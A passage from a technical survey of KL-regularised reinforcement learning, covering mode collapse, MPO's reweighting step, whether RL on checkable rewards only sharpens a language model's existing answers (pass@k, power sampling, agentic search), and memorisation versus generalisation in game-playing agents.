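The common right answer is three times as likely as the rare one under the reference policy. This ratio is the same at every β in the table because both answers earn the same reward, so the exponential factor cancels. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that weakening the penalty therefore cannot make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one. The paper proposes raising the rewards of rare good answers. In the example, adding β ln 3 = 0.55 to the rare answer's reward makes the two equally likely.

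Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem, because a small β magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the rare answer earned 1.01 instead of 1, it would become about 7,300 times as likely as the common one.

An answer that has zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the target, whatever its reward. Developers also train diffusion models on rewards. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same target for image generators, with the original generator as the reference. If that generator were a perfectly trained diffusion model, it could produce only its training images, so the reward could only change how often each one appeared.

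The formula also depends on the kind of penalty. Adding a bonus for randomness, as *FERPO* (2026) does, raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which brings the probabilities of equally good answers closer together. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). It is proportional to π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant larger than any reward. In the example with β = 0.5, this gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19.

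Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, does not optimise exactly for the exponential target. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its penalty acts essentially like the reversed penalty where training settles. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, which further changes the optimum. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, computing the penalty in several ways. The version whose average gradient matched the stated objective produced better models than the biased versions, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. The code many developers use may therefore optimise something other than the formula they intend it to.

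### When actions have uncertain consequences

For an agent that takes many steps, the target at each state has the same form:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus any penalties at later steps. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives this step-by-step objective by matching distributions over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

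In a random environment, the agent may be unable to match the trajectory target. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, a gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal chances, and the reference policy chooses between them evenly. With β = 0.5, multiplying each trajectory's probability by exp(return/β) and normalising gives a target in which the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles. But no policy can change the gamble's odds. The best achievable policy still gambles half the time, because both actions pay 1 on average. Language models avoid this difficulty when they only write text, because choosing a word always adds that word to the answer.

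### Reweighting actions, then fitting a network

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) is the clearest case of a nonparametric policy in reinforcement learning, because it actually computes one. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, designed it for simulated robots. The algorithm draws previously visited states from a store called the replay buffer and samples several actions for each state from the current policy. A separate network estimates the value Q of every action. The algorithm then gives action aᵢ in state s the weight

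qᵢ = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, aⱼ)/η)

where η plays the role of β. The algorithm sets η so that the new distribution stays within a fixed average KL divergence of the current policy. The current policy's probabilities do not appear in the weights because the actions were already sampled from it.

For example, suppose the sampled steering angles are −20, 0, 10 and 40 degrees, with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 2. With η = 1, the weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. This weighted list is the nonparametric policy for that state. The algorithm then trains the policy network to give the heavily weighted actions a higher probability, with a limit on how far the network may change. If the network outputs a single Gaussian and fits this list as closely as possible, its mean moves from 7.5 degrees, the unweighted average of the samples, to about 12.

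The nonparametric policy is defined only at the sampled states. A kernel-weighted policy would fill the gaps by averaging the actions from nearby states, but MPO uses the network for this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they fit the network "to achieve generalization in state space". All the policy's generalisation to new states therefore comes from this second step, and the target formula does not specify how it should happen. The network might copy its behaviour from the most similar training state or follow a rule that covers all of them, and both would fit the same weighted lists. The value estimates must generalise too, but they also come from a network.

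The algorithm replaces the weighted lists with new ones at every update, and the lists seem to have little effect on what the agent finally learns. When the researchers used a parametric distribution instead on three simulated tasks, the agent learned more slowly, but its final performance was only slightly worse.

Fitting the network can also lose features of the target distribution. MPO minimises the KL divergence from the weighted actions to the network, KL(q ‖ π), the same direction as in ordinary supervised learning. If the weight is split evenly between swerving left and right around an obstacle, the mean of the best single Gaussian steers straight at it, like the drivers' average steering angle. Minimising KL(π ‖ q), as the penalised objective does, would centre the Gaussian on one side. Both directions give the same policy if the network can represent the target exactly.

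### How far the analogy with density estimation goes

In both density estimation and penalised reinforcement learning, we can write down the unrestricted optimum and compare a network with it. A diffusion model at this optimum reproduces its training set, so a useful network has to differ from it. The optimal policy in penalised reinforcement learning is the behaviour the designer asked for, and departing from it lowers the objective. A network's failure to reach the optimum therefore explains novelty in diffusion models but not generalisation in agents.

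A density estimator receives its data before training starts, whereas the agent has to find its own. If the policy gives a right answer once in a million attempts, that answer will rarely appear during training, even if the target distribution gives it high probability. A supervised learner could train on that answer directly, as an example.

The target also depends on a learnt value function, and errors in that function have an exponential effect on an action's weight. With η = 0.2, overestimating an action's value by 1 multiplies its weight by exp(5), or about 150. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to MPO, warns that poor value estimates can move the policy in the wrong direction. Its method limits each update partly for that reason.

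The states an agent visits also change with its policy, whereas the examples in density estimation stay the same as the model improves. A car that learns to brake earlier will meet obstacles at different distances and speeds from those in its replay buffer. A close fit on the old states does not guarantee good actions in the new ones. An imitation learner has the same problem when its mistakes lead it to unfamiliar states.

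MPO's target moves too, because each update uses the current policy as the reference. If the values stayed the same, k updates would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kQ/η), the same as dividing η by k. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 0.5 reduce the wrong answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.03. Repeated updates therefore drive the policy towards the best action, even though each one includes a penalty. The follow-up describes this as premature convergence, since the best action sampled so far may not be the best available. The follow-up slows the loss of variety by updating the mean and spread of a Gaussian policy separately.

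Without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward action, or on several if they tie. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. A weak penalty opposes it very little. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the best strategy's share of the target. If the reference policy chooses that strategy 10% of the time and its reward exceeds all others by 1, its share is at least 99% once β is below about 0.15.

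Korbak and colleagues conclude from the collapse that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for training language models, which should keep a variety of answers. The argument is weaker for a robot. If one way of grasping a cup is best, a policy that always uses it is successful, and there is no reason to make it reproduce a distribution of grasps.

The analogy works best for a language model trained on a fixed list of prompts, with a program that checks its answers. The prompts do not change with the policy, the reward does not have to be estimated by a learnt model, and the reference model can stay fixed. The language model still has to generate the answers it is trained on.

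### One template for three kinds of training

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, extends MPO's two steps to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and to supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on chosen answers. The first step defines a posterior from a reference model and a signal, such as examples or rewards. The second fits a network to that posterior by minimising the KL divergence from the posterior to the network. For penalised reinforcement learning, this amounts to fine-tuning on answers drawn from the reference model, each weighted by exp(r/β).

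The two fits have the same target, but they give the same result only if the network can represent that target, which is a strong assumption. Otherwise they can differ, because the penalised objective minimises the divergence in the other direction, as the derivation above shows. For in-context learning, Fan also assumes that a network can closely approximate the ideal predictor and that training finds such a network. These assumptions do not address how a network of limited size, trained on limited data, behaves on new inputs.

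Reweighting also needs samples that overlap with the target. If only one in 1,000 reference answers is right and β is very small, 1,000 samples carry about as much information as a single sample from the target. Fan uses this requirement to explain why developers usually fine-tune on good answers before reinforcement learning. In one demonstration, a model with 4 billion weights attempted mathematics problems, but the grader could read an answer in only 0.6% of its outputs. For 99.2% of the prompts, every attempt earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Doubling the length limit and switching off the model's extended reasoning reduced the share of such prompts to 60%. The model probably failed more from unfinished answers than from missing knowledge, but the demonstration shows how much the training data depend on the agent's own output.

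Fan's other experiments give the theory limited support. When samples stayed close to the reference model, GRPO and a related method, PPO, changed the network in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 1.000), as expected, since GRPO is a modification of PPO and both used the same rewards. The comparison between GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning is more relevant, and there the cosine similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. Fan replies that the theory equates the methods' targets and the form of their updates, not the directions of those updates. But in that case, the theory cannot be used to predict that the two methods will produce similar networks after a realistic amount of training.

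On 256 mathematics problems, a reward-weighted method that trains the model to reproduce what it does with extra context solved 106, supervised fine-tuning solved 100 and GRPO solved 97. These differences are within statistical error. Even equal scores would not show that the methods had reached the same distribution, because many distributions over answers have the same accuracy.

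## Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a language model's existing distribution?

Short reinforcement-learning runs on problems that a language model can already solve occasionally mostly sharpen its existing distribution. They make correct answers much more frequent, but the model before reinforcement learning catches up if it gets enough attempts. Some longer runs, and some agents that work through many steps, have gone beyond what the earlier model achieved in the number of attempts tested.

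The debate is about training on checkable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The sharpening hypothesis is that this training only concentrates probability on correct answers that the base model (the model before this training) already gives. The reward-tilted target of penalised reinforcement learning fits this description, because it only reweights the reference policy's answers. However, many developers train without the penalty, and the target for one problem doesn't show how training on it changes the answers to others.

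### Counting attempts

Researchers usually test the hypothesis with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average pass@128 falls from 0.96 to 0.56. If we plot both models' pass@k against k, the curves cross.

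Crossing curves show that training made some problems, like B here, harder to solve. Training could still have made a few other problems newly solvable, because a larger number of losses would hide those gains in the curves. To find out, we have to compare which problems each model solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did both. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion with versions that other developers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The trained models did better at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics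 with pictures gave similar curves. On AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

A base model might get a final answer right by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems. Each model had 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23, so luck alone rarely explains why a problem counted as solved. The same check on AIME covered only six or seven problems per model.

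In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still trailed the base model at large k, so the loss of variety only partly explains the gap. Adding a small KL penalty, which one might expect to protect rare answers, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

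Their perplexity analysis is less convincing, because an answer can have low perplexity and still be unlikely to be generated. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model would be highly likely to generate them. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 heads in a row has a lower perplexity than a typical 100 flips with ten tails, but happens only about once in 38,000 tries.

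A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that stronger model's written solutions, beat its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect when training lets a model solve more problems, but it showed no such gain after these runs of reinforcement learning.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but got right after training. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which draws on training runs that used only one or a few graphics processors, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

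### Three meanings of "nothing new"

People who say that reinforcement learning adds nothing new may mean that it adds no answers to the model's support, the set of answers with a probability above zero. This is almost trivially true, because a language model normally gives every token some probability at every step, so its support already includes every answer of finite length. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of samples, k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their sampler did exclude some answers by dropping the least likely tokens at each step, but that restriction came from the sampler rather than the model.

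A more useful claim is that, at a given number of attempts, the trained model solves no problems that the base model can't. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the support stays the same, but the base model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the trained model has a new ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of support, not as support itself.

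The claim can also be about the computation inside the network. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts by a lucky guess, and the trained model solves it every time by a learned method. With 100,000 attempts, both models have a pass@k of almost 1, although they solve the problem differently. Pass@k therefore cannot show that training left the computation unchanged. Yue and colleagues' results support the claim about solved problems, for their models and up to about 1,000 attempts. Their broader conclusion, that the trained models have no new reasoning patterns, needs a different kind of evidence.

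### Sharpening a model without training it

If training only sharpens, we should be able to get the same effect by sampling differently from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises the base probability p of each complete answer y to a power α and renormalises:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

If three answers have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the power distribution with α = 2 squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides by the sum of the squares to get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the likeliest answer is right and the others are wrong, accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. If the likeliest answer is wrong and the other two are right, accuracy falls from 40% to 22%, because the power distribution uses only the base model's probabilities. The reward-tilted target with β = 0.5 raised accuracy in this second case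 to 83% because it also uses the reward, which is higher for right answers.

Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time, which gives a different result from sharpening over complete answers. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Opening B has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with B has probability 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, as halving the temperature does, gives A a share of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives A 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%.

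Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the two methods' odds for any pair of next tokens differ by a factor that depends on how spread out the continuations are. In this example the factor is 3, the number of continuations after B, which a sampler cannot compute from the next-token probabilities alone.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The program writes part of an answer, picks a random position in it, and has the base model rewrite everything from there on. It then keeps the new version with probability

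min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old | new)/q(new | old))

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. A likelier version tends to survive, and a less likely one occasionally does. After ten such attempts, the program adds another block of 192 tokens and repeats. It never checks whether an answer is correct.

With α = 4, a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights scored as follows on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). The GRPO version was trained only on mathematics.

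| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers most of the gain from training but generates about nine times as many tokens. Its outputs also stayed varied, and its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1. But low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of its gain on MATH500. Karan and Du's most striking result against GRPO, 73% to 13% on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini. GRPO had barely improved that model on mathematics and had made it worse at programming, so the GRPO-trained model was a weak baseline.

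The gains also probably do not come from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not reach it in a realistic amount of computation. At high α, Karan and Du's sampler acts like a hill-climbing algorithm, accepting almost any likelier version of an answer and then getting stuck. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a sampler 7 to 40 times as fast, which develops many answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 answers, the final ones had only six distinct beginnings among them.

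Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler rule, which keeps the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens and duplicates them. On MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter base model, this scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. Choosing likely text was apparently enough to nearly match Power-SMC on this test.

### Likelihood or correctness as the reward

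Training can also aim directly at the power distribution. Tomihari and Sato use the model's own log-probability, log π_ref(y), as the reward in the penalised objective. The target is then proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(log π_ref(y)/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Sharpening and ordinary reinforcement learning thus become the same procedure with different rewards. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening improves accuracy to the extent that correctness and log-probability vary together. In the example with three answers, it helps if the likeliest one is right and does harm if it is wrong.

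Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used this equivalence to compare the two rewards fairly. They trained three instruction-tuned models, with 3 or 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers, and others rewarded answers that were likely under the starting model. The training method was otherwise the same.

Rewarding likelihood improved the model at first, but further training made it much worse. The Qwen2.5 model reached 63.5% on MATH500 at its best checkpoint but ended at 19.6%, whereas rewarding correct answers gave 66.9% at the end of training. The gap between the two rewards was wider on harder competition problems, which were tested with the 4-billion-weight model. On those problems, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling. Rewarding likelihood did better than power sampling if training stopped early, and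 rewarding correctness did best.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to answer length. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short answers tend to be more likely. If each token of a 300-token solution has probability 0.97, the whole solution has probability 0.0001. A five-token guess whose tokens each have probability 0.4 is about 95 times as likely. The training reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which means the optimiser was successfully maximising a bad target.

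To test this explanation, they computed the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early gave no advantage. The Qwen2.5 model then ended at 60.0% instead of 19.6%. The model rewarded for correctness under the same condition reached 65.8%, so length explains the collapse but not the whole difference between the two rewards.

These results rule out one form of the sharpening hypothesis, that reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely. But the reward also provides information about which of the base model's answers are correct, which the base model's probabilities reflect only imperfectly. Reinforcement learning could use this information to raise the probability of correct answers without enabling the model to solve new problems, and these results don't rule that out.

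Mittal and colleagues also found that rewarding correctness raised pass@k on the hard problems, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues. But a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has learned something new. Talwar and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights towards the power distribution, using no information about which answers were right. Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised its pass@k on MATH500 at large k, and strong sharpening (α = 4) lowered it. Mild sharpening probably helps by removing random slips that spoil long solutions. The same training made a base model's answers uselessly short, as Mittal and colleagues' explanation predicts.

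### Agents that search

The most prominent counterexample is *KARL* (2026), a paper from the software company Databricks, which describes language-model agents trained to answer questions by repeatedly searching a document collection, sometimes for 200 steps. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, an agent did better with two attempts than its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16. Performance rose at every number of attempts tested, not only for a single attempt.

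The paper describes this as solving problems in two attempts that the base model cannot solve in 16, but the measurement does not support a claim that strong. Each answer was a report, graded by how many of the required facts it contained, and the team averaged the best grade for each question. The trained agent's best of two had a higher average than the base model's best of 16, which does not show that there was any question the base model could not answer. Sixteen attempts is also fewer than the tens or hundreds that Yue and colleagues' base models needed to catch up.

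Another test in the paper follows individual questions. Of those that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent answered 37.2% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. These questions were left out of the training, so if the improvement is real, the agent must have learned something from other questions that carried over to them. However, a model with a 3% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row. If all the failed questions were like that, the base model would solve about 39% of them in another 16 attempts. The paper reports no such repeat, so the results for average grades are the better evidence.

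On long tasks, small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. If a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 0.5% of attempts and has an 8% chance of at least one success in 16. If training raises the reliability of each step to 97%, the agent completes the task in 22% of attempts and has a 39% chance of at least one success in two. Two attempts after training are then more likely to succeed than 16 before it, although the agent could already perform every step. Training would have given the agent a new capability at a realistic number of attempts, without making any previously impossible output possible and perhaps without adding any new computation.

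*KARL* also traces part of the improvement to how the agent summarises the record of its searches, which it has to do when the record gets too long. On one benchmark, accuracy was 44% when the base model did both the searching and the summarising. It rose to 54% when the trained model only wrote the summaries, to 46% when it only did the searching, and to 57% when it did both. Most of the gain therefore came from better summaries, a skill hardly needed in tests that ask for a single written answer. Training also made the searches more varied, with agents finding 37% more distinct documents on that benchmark, whereas training on mathematics usually reduces variety.

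### Longer training and unfamiliar skills

Ordinary training has difficulty with problems beyond the base model's range because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also notes, failed attempts alone leave nothing to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training makes eight attempts per problem, all eight fail more than 99% of the time and the model learns nothing from them. The limit that Yue and colleagues measured could therefore come from how little the model explores rather than from an inherent limit of learning from rewards.

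Developers have tried to move this limit by training for longer or by making more attempts at each problem during training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites ProRL, which kept improving over thousands of training steps, and BroRL, which found good solutions more often by making more attempts per problem. Tomihari and Sato also cite evidence that models trained for longer can beat their base models even when both get many attempts at test time. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, raising the number of training attempts from eight to 32 per problem improved pass@k slightly, and the base model still won at large k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes from its own experiments that short training mainly draws out existing ability, and that sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

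The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training the same partly trained model. When the model was trained on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning on the same questions only sharpened its distribution. Without that first step, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper attributes the difference to the worked solutions, which had already taught the model what it would otherwise have learned through reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the model without reinforcement learning would have caught up.

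The cleanest test is to train on something the base model cannot have seen. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) uses questions about fictional worlds, whose facts appear nowhere in the pretraining data. Answering them requires combining several facts, and models trained on them also improved on real-world questions of the same kind. Recalled facts cannot explain an improvement on the fictional questions. But pretraining data contain many examples of combining facts, so the experiment does not show that the skill was new.

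*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) cites a closer test by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine elementary skills in ways that its earlier training had not explicitly taught. This is the best candidate for a new ability, although the model already had the elementary skills. Some of the improvement could still come from greater reliability at each step. If all of it did, success would keep falling by the same factor with every operation added to a problem. Tests on combinations longer than any in training could therefore show whether the model had learned a method of combining skills or had only become more reliable at each step.

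## Do reinforcement-learning agents memorise the situations they trained in?

An agent that trains on ten game levels mostly memorises them, while one that trains on many thousands usually plays new levels about as well as the ones it trained on. This question is easier to study in games and simulated buildings than in language models, because researchers know everything the agent has seen. Some agents are also designed to store their experience in a file, which lets researchers see how an agent performs from memory alone.

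### Agents that store every transition

Kernel-based reinforcement learning, which Ormoneit and Sen introduced in 2002, works from a file of transitions. Each one consists of a state sᵢ, an action, a reward rᵢ and the next state s′ᵢ. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the method's estimate of the return from taking action a in any state s:

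Q(s, a) = Σᵢ κ(s, sᵢ) [rᵢ + γ V(s′ᵢ)]

The sum covers the stored transitions in which the agent took action a. The weights κ come from a kernel and add up to 1, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the highest Q(s′, a) over all actions. The formula uses V only at the states where stored transitions ended. The program starts these values at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing, which is called value iteration.

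Suppose a robot in a corridor has stored three moves. It went forward from 0 to 1 metre for no reward, forward from 1 to 2 metres, where it reached a charger, for a reward of 1, and back from 1 to 0 for no reward. The model has three states, at 0, 1 and 2 metres. With γ = 0.9 and a bandwidth of 0.3 metres, V is about 0.9 at 0 metres, about 1 at 1 metre, and 0 at the charger, where the episode ends. The two forward moves may come from different episodes, but value iteration joins them into one route.

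At 0.4 metres, a position that is not in the file, the estimated value is 0.92 for going forward and 0.81 for going back, so the robot heads for the charger. At 5 metres, the closest stored forward move is still the one that reached the charger, so the estimate for going forward is 1 and the robot drives forward, away from the charger.

Ormoneit and Sen proved that the chance of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero as the number of stored transitions for every action grows and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate. Hansen (2017), in *Deep Episodic Value Iteration for Model-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the proof requires nearby states to have similar consequences. Each round also compares every stored transition with every other, so ten times as much data takes 100 times as much computation.

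Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, calculated how much data a related method needs. The method stores a value for each action at points on a grid and averages over nearby points. If the states have d coordinates and the agent explores at random in a well-behaved environment, the method needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+3) steps to bring every value within ε of the truth. They proved that no method can improve on 1/ε^(d+2) in the worst case, which is the same exponent that the minimax rate for densities gives when the smoothness s is 1. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as much data with two coordinates, and at least about 4.3 billion times as much with 30.

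Low dimension does not help if the agent cannot reach the states it needs to learn about. In one of Shah and Xie's examples, every step sends the agent back to the first state with probability ½, whatever it does. If the agent moves forward one state whenever it isn't sent back, it needs about a million steps to reach the twentieth state.

### Playing Atari from memory

Episodic control stores the return that followed each action and, in a new state, averages the returns from the most similar stored states. It usually does this without value iteration. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (Long, Blair and van Hoof, 2022) describes an agent of this kind for Atari games. A fixed formula compresses the last four screens into 289 numbers, which keep the broad shapes and lose the fine detail. For each action, the agent averages the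 values of the 64 nearest stored states, then takes the action with the highest average.

After 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, the nearest-neighbour agent's median score was 31% of the way from random play to human play. The best deep agent in the comparison reached 42%, and the other deep agents that started from scratch scored below 29%. The nearest-neighbour agent needed about seven minutes on one machine for all 57 games in the full Atari set, while the best deep agent needed more than 260 hours.

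The agent's median score reached 61% after 750,000 actions and was no higher after a million. Long and colleagues would expect this, because a fixed compression cannot adapt to what matters in each game. The agent also depends on good exploration. When several actions looked equally good, it normally favoured the least familiar one, and choosing at random instead lowered the median from 31% to 12%.

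Atari games also favour agents that memorise. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents in these games keep meeting nearly identical states.

Hansen trained a network to supply the similarity measure instead of fixing it in advance. The agent moved through small sets of connected states and saw each state as a handwritten character. After training on many such tasks, it could solve tasks with new characters and layouts without changing its weights, once it had stored five examples from each state. A standard deep agent had to learn the new tasks almost from scratch.

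If an agent relies only on memory, it should succeed in new situations that are close to stored ones under its similarity measure, and often fail in others. This prediction is strong when the measure is fixed, such as pixel distance, but much weaker when a network learns the measure, because the network could place all situations that need the same action close together. Such an agent would be hard to distinguish from one that had learnt a rule.

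### Levels the agent has never seen

Before 2018, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the levels they had trained on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10 to 10,000 grid mazes and tested them on new ones. The agents had to collect objects that gave positive rewards and avoid those that gave negative rewards, and could score at most 2.1 points. On the simplest mazes, every agent reached the maximum in training. On new mazes, convolutional agents scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of the game Zelda often did worse than random play on other levels.

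Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, but kept the rewards the same whenever a training maze came up again. The agents could now do well only by memorising, and they still scored 2.0 on 1,000 training mazes. The same networks could therefore memorise 1,000 mazes, but learnt to solve new ones when the rewards followed a rule. Fully connected networks also reached the maximum on 1,000 ordinary mazes but scored only 1.6 on new ones, so architecture affects generalisation here too.

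An agent can memorise a maze by remembering what to do in each position, rather than a fixed sequence of moves. Agents trained on ten mazes still scored well on them when Zhang and colleagues started them in random positions or made the game sometimes repeat the previous move. Remembering what to do in each position would still work under these conditions, which would make a fixed sequence fail.

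Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels and the agent has to reach a coin without hitting an obstacle. They trained two networks for 256 million steps, with these percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
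|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The deeper network did better on both the training levels and the new ones, so fitting the training levels well did not reduce generalisation. The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game. In mazes where the agent could see only a small area around itself, the gap between training and new levels was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training levels and disappeared at about 128,000.

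In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average score on the training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of levels grew from 100 to 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Memorising each level separately would explain the fall, because the agent visits each level less often when there are more of them, but it would not explain the rise. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that help with hard ones.

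The 2019 study extended the test to the 16 Procgen games. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones, and larger networks did better on new levels. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, roughly as in Atari. Agents got through the first several levels of most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues randomised the order, they found that the agents had learnt almost nothing about the game in general.

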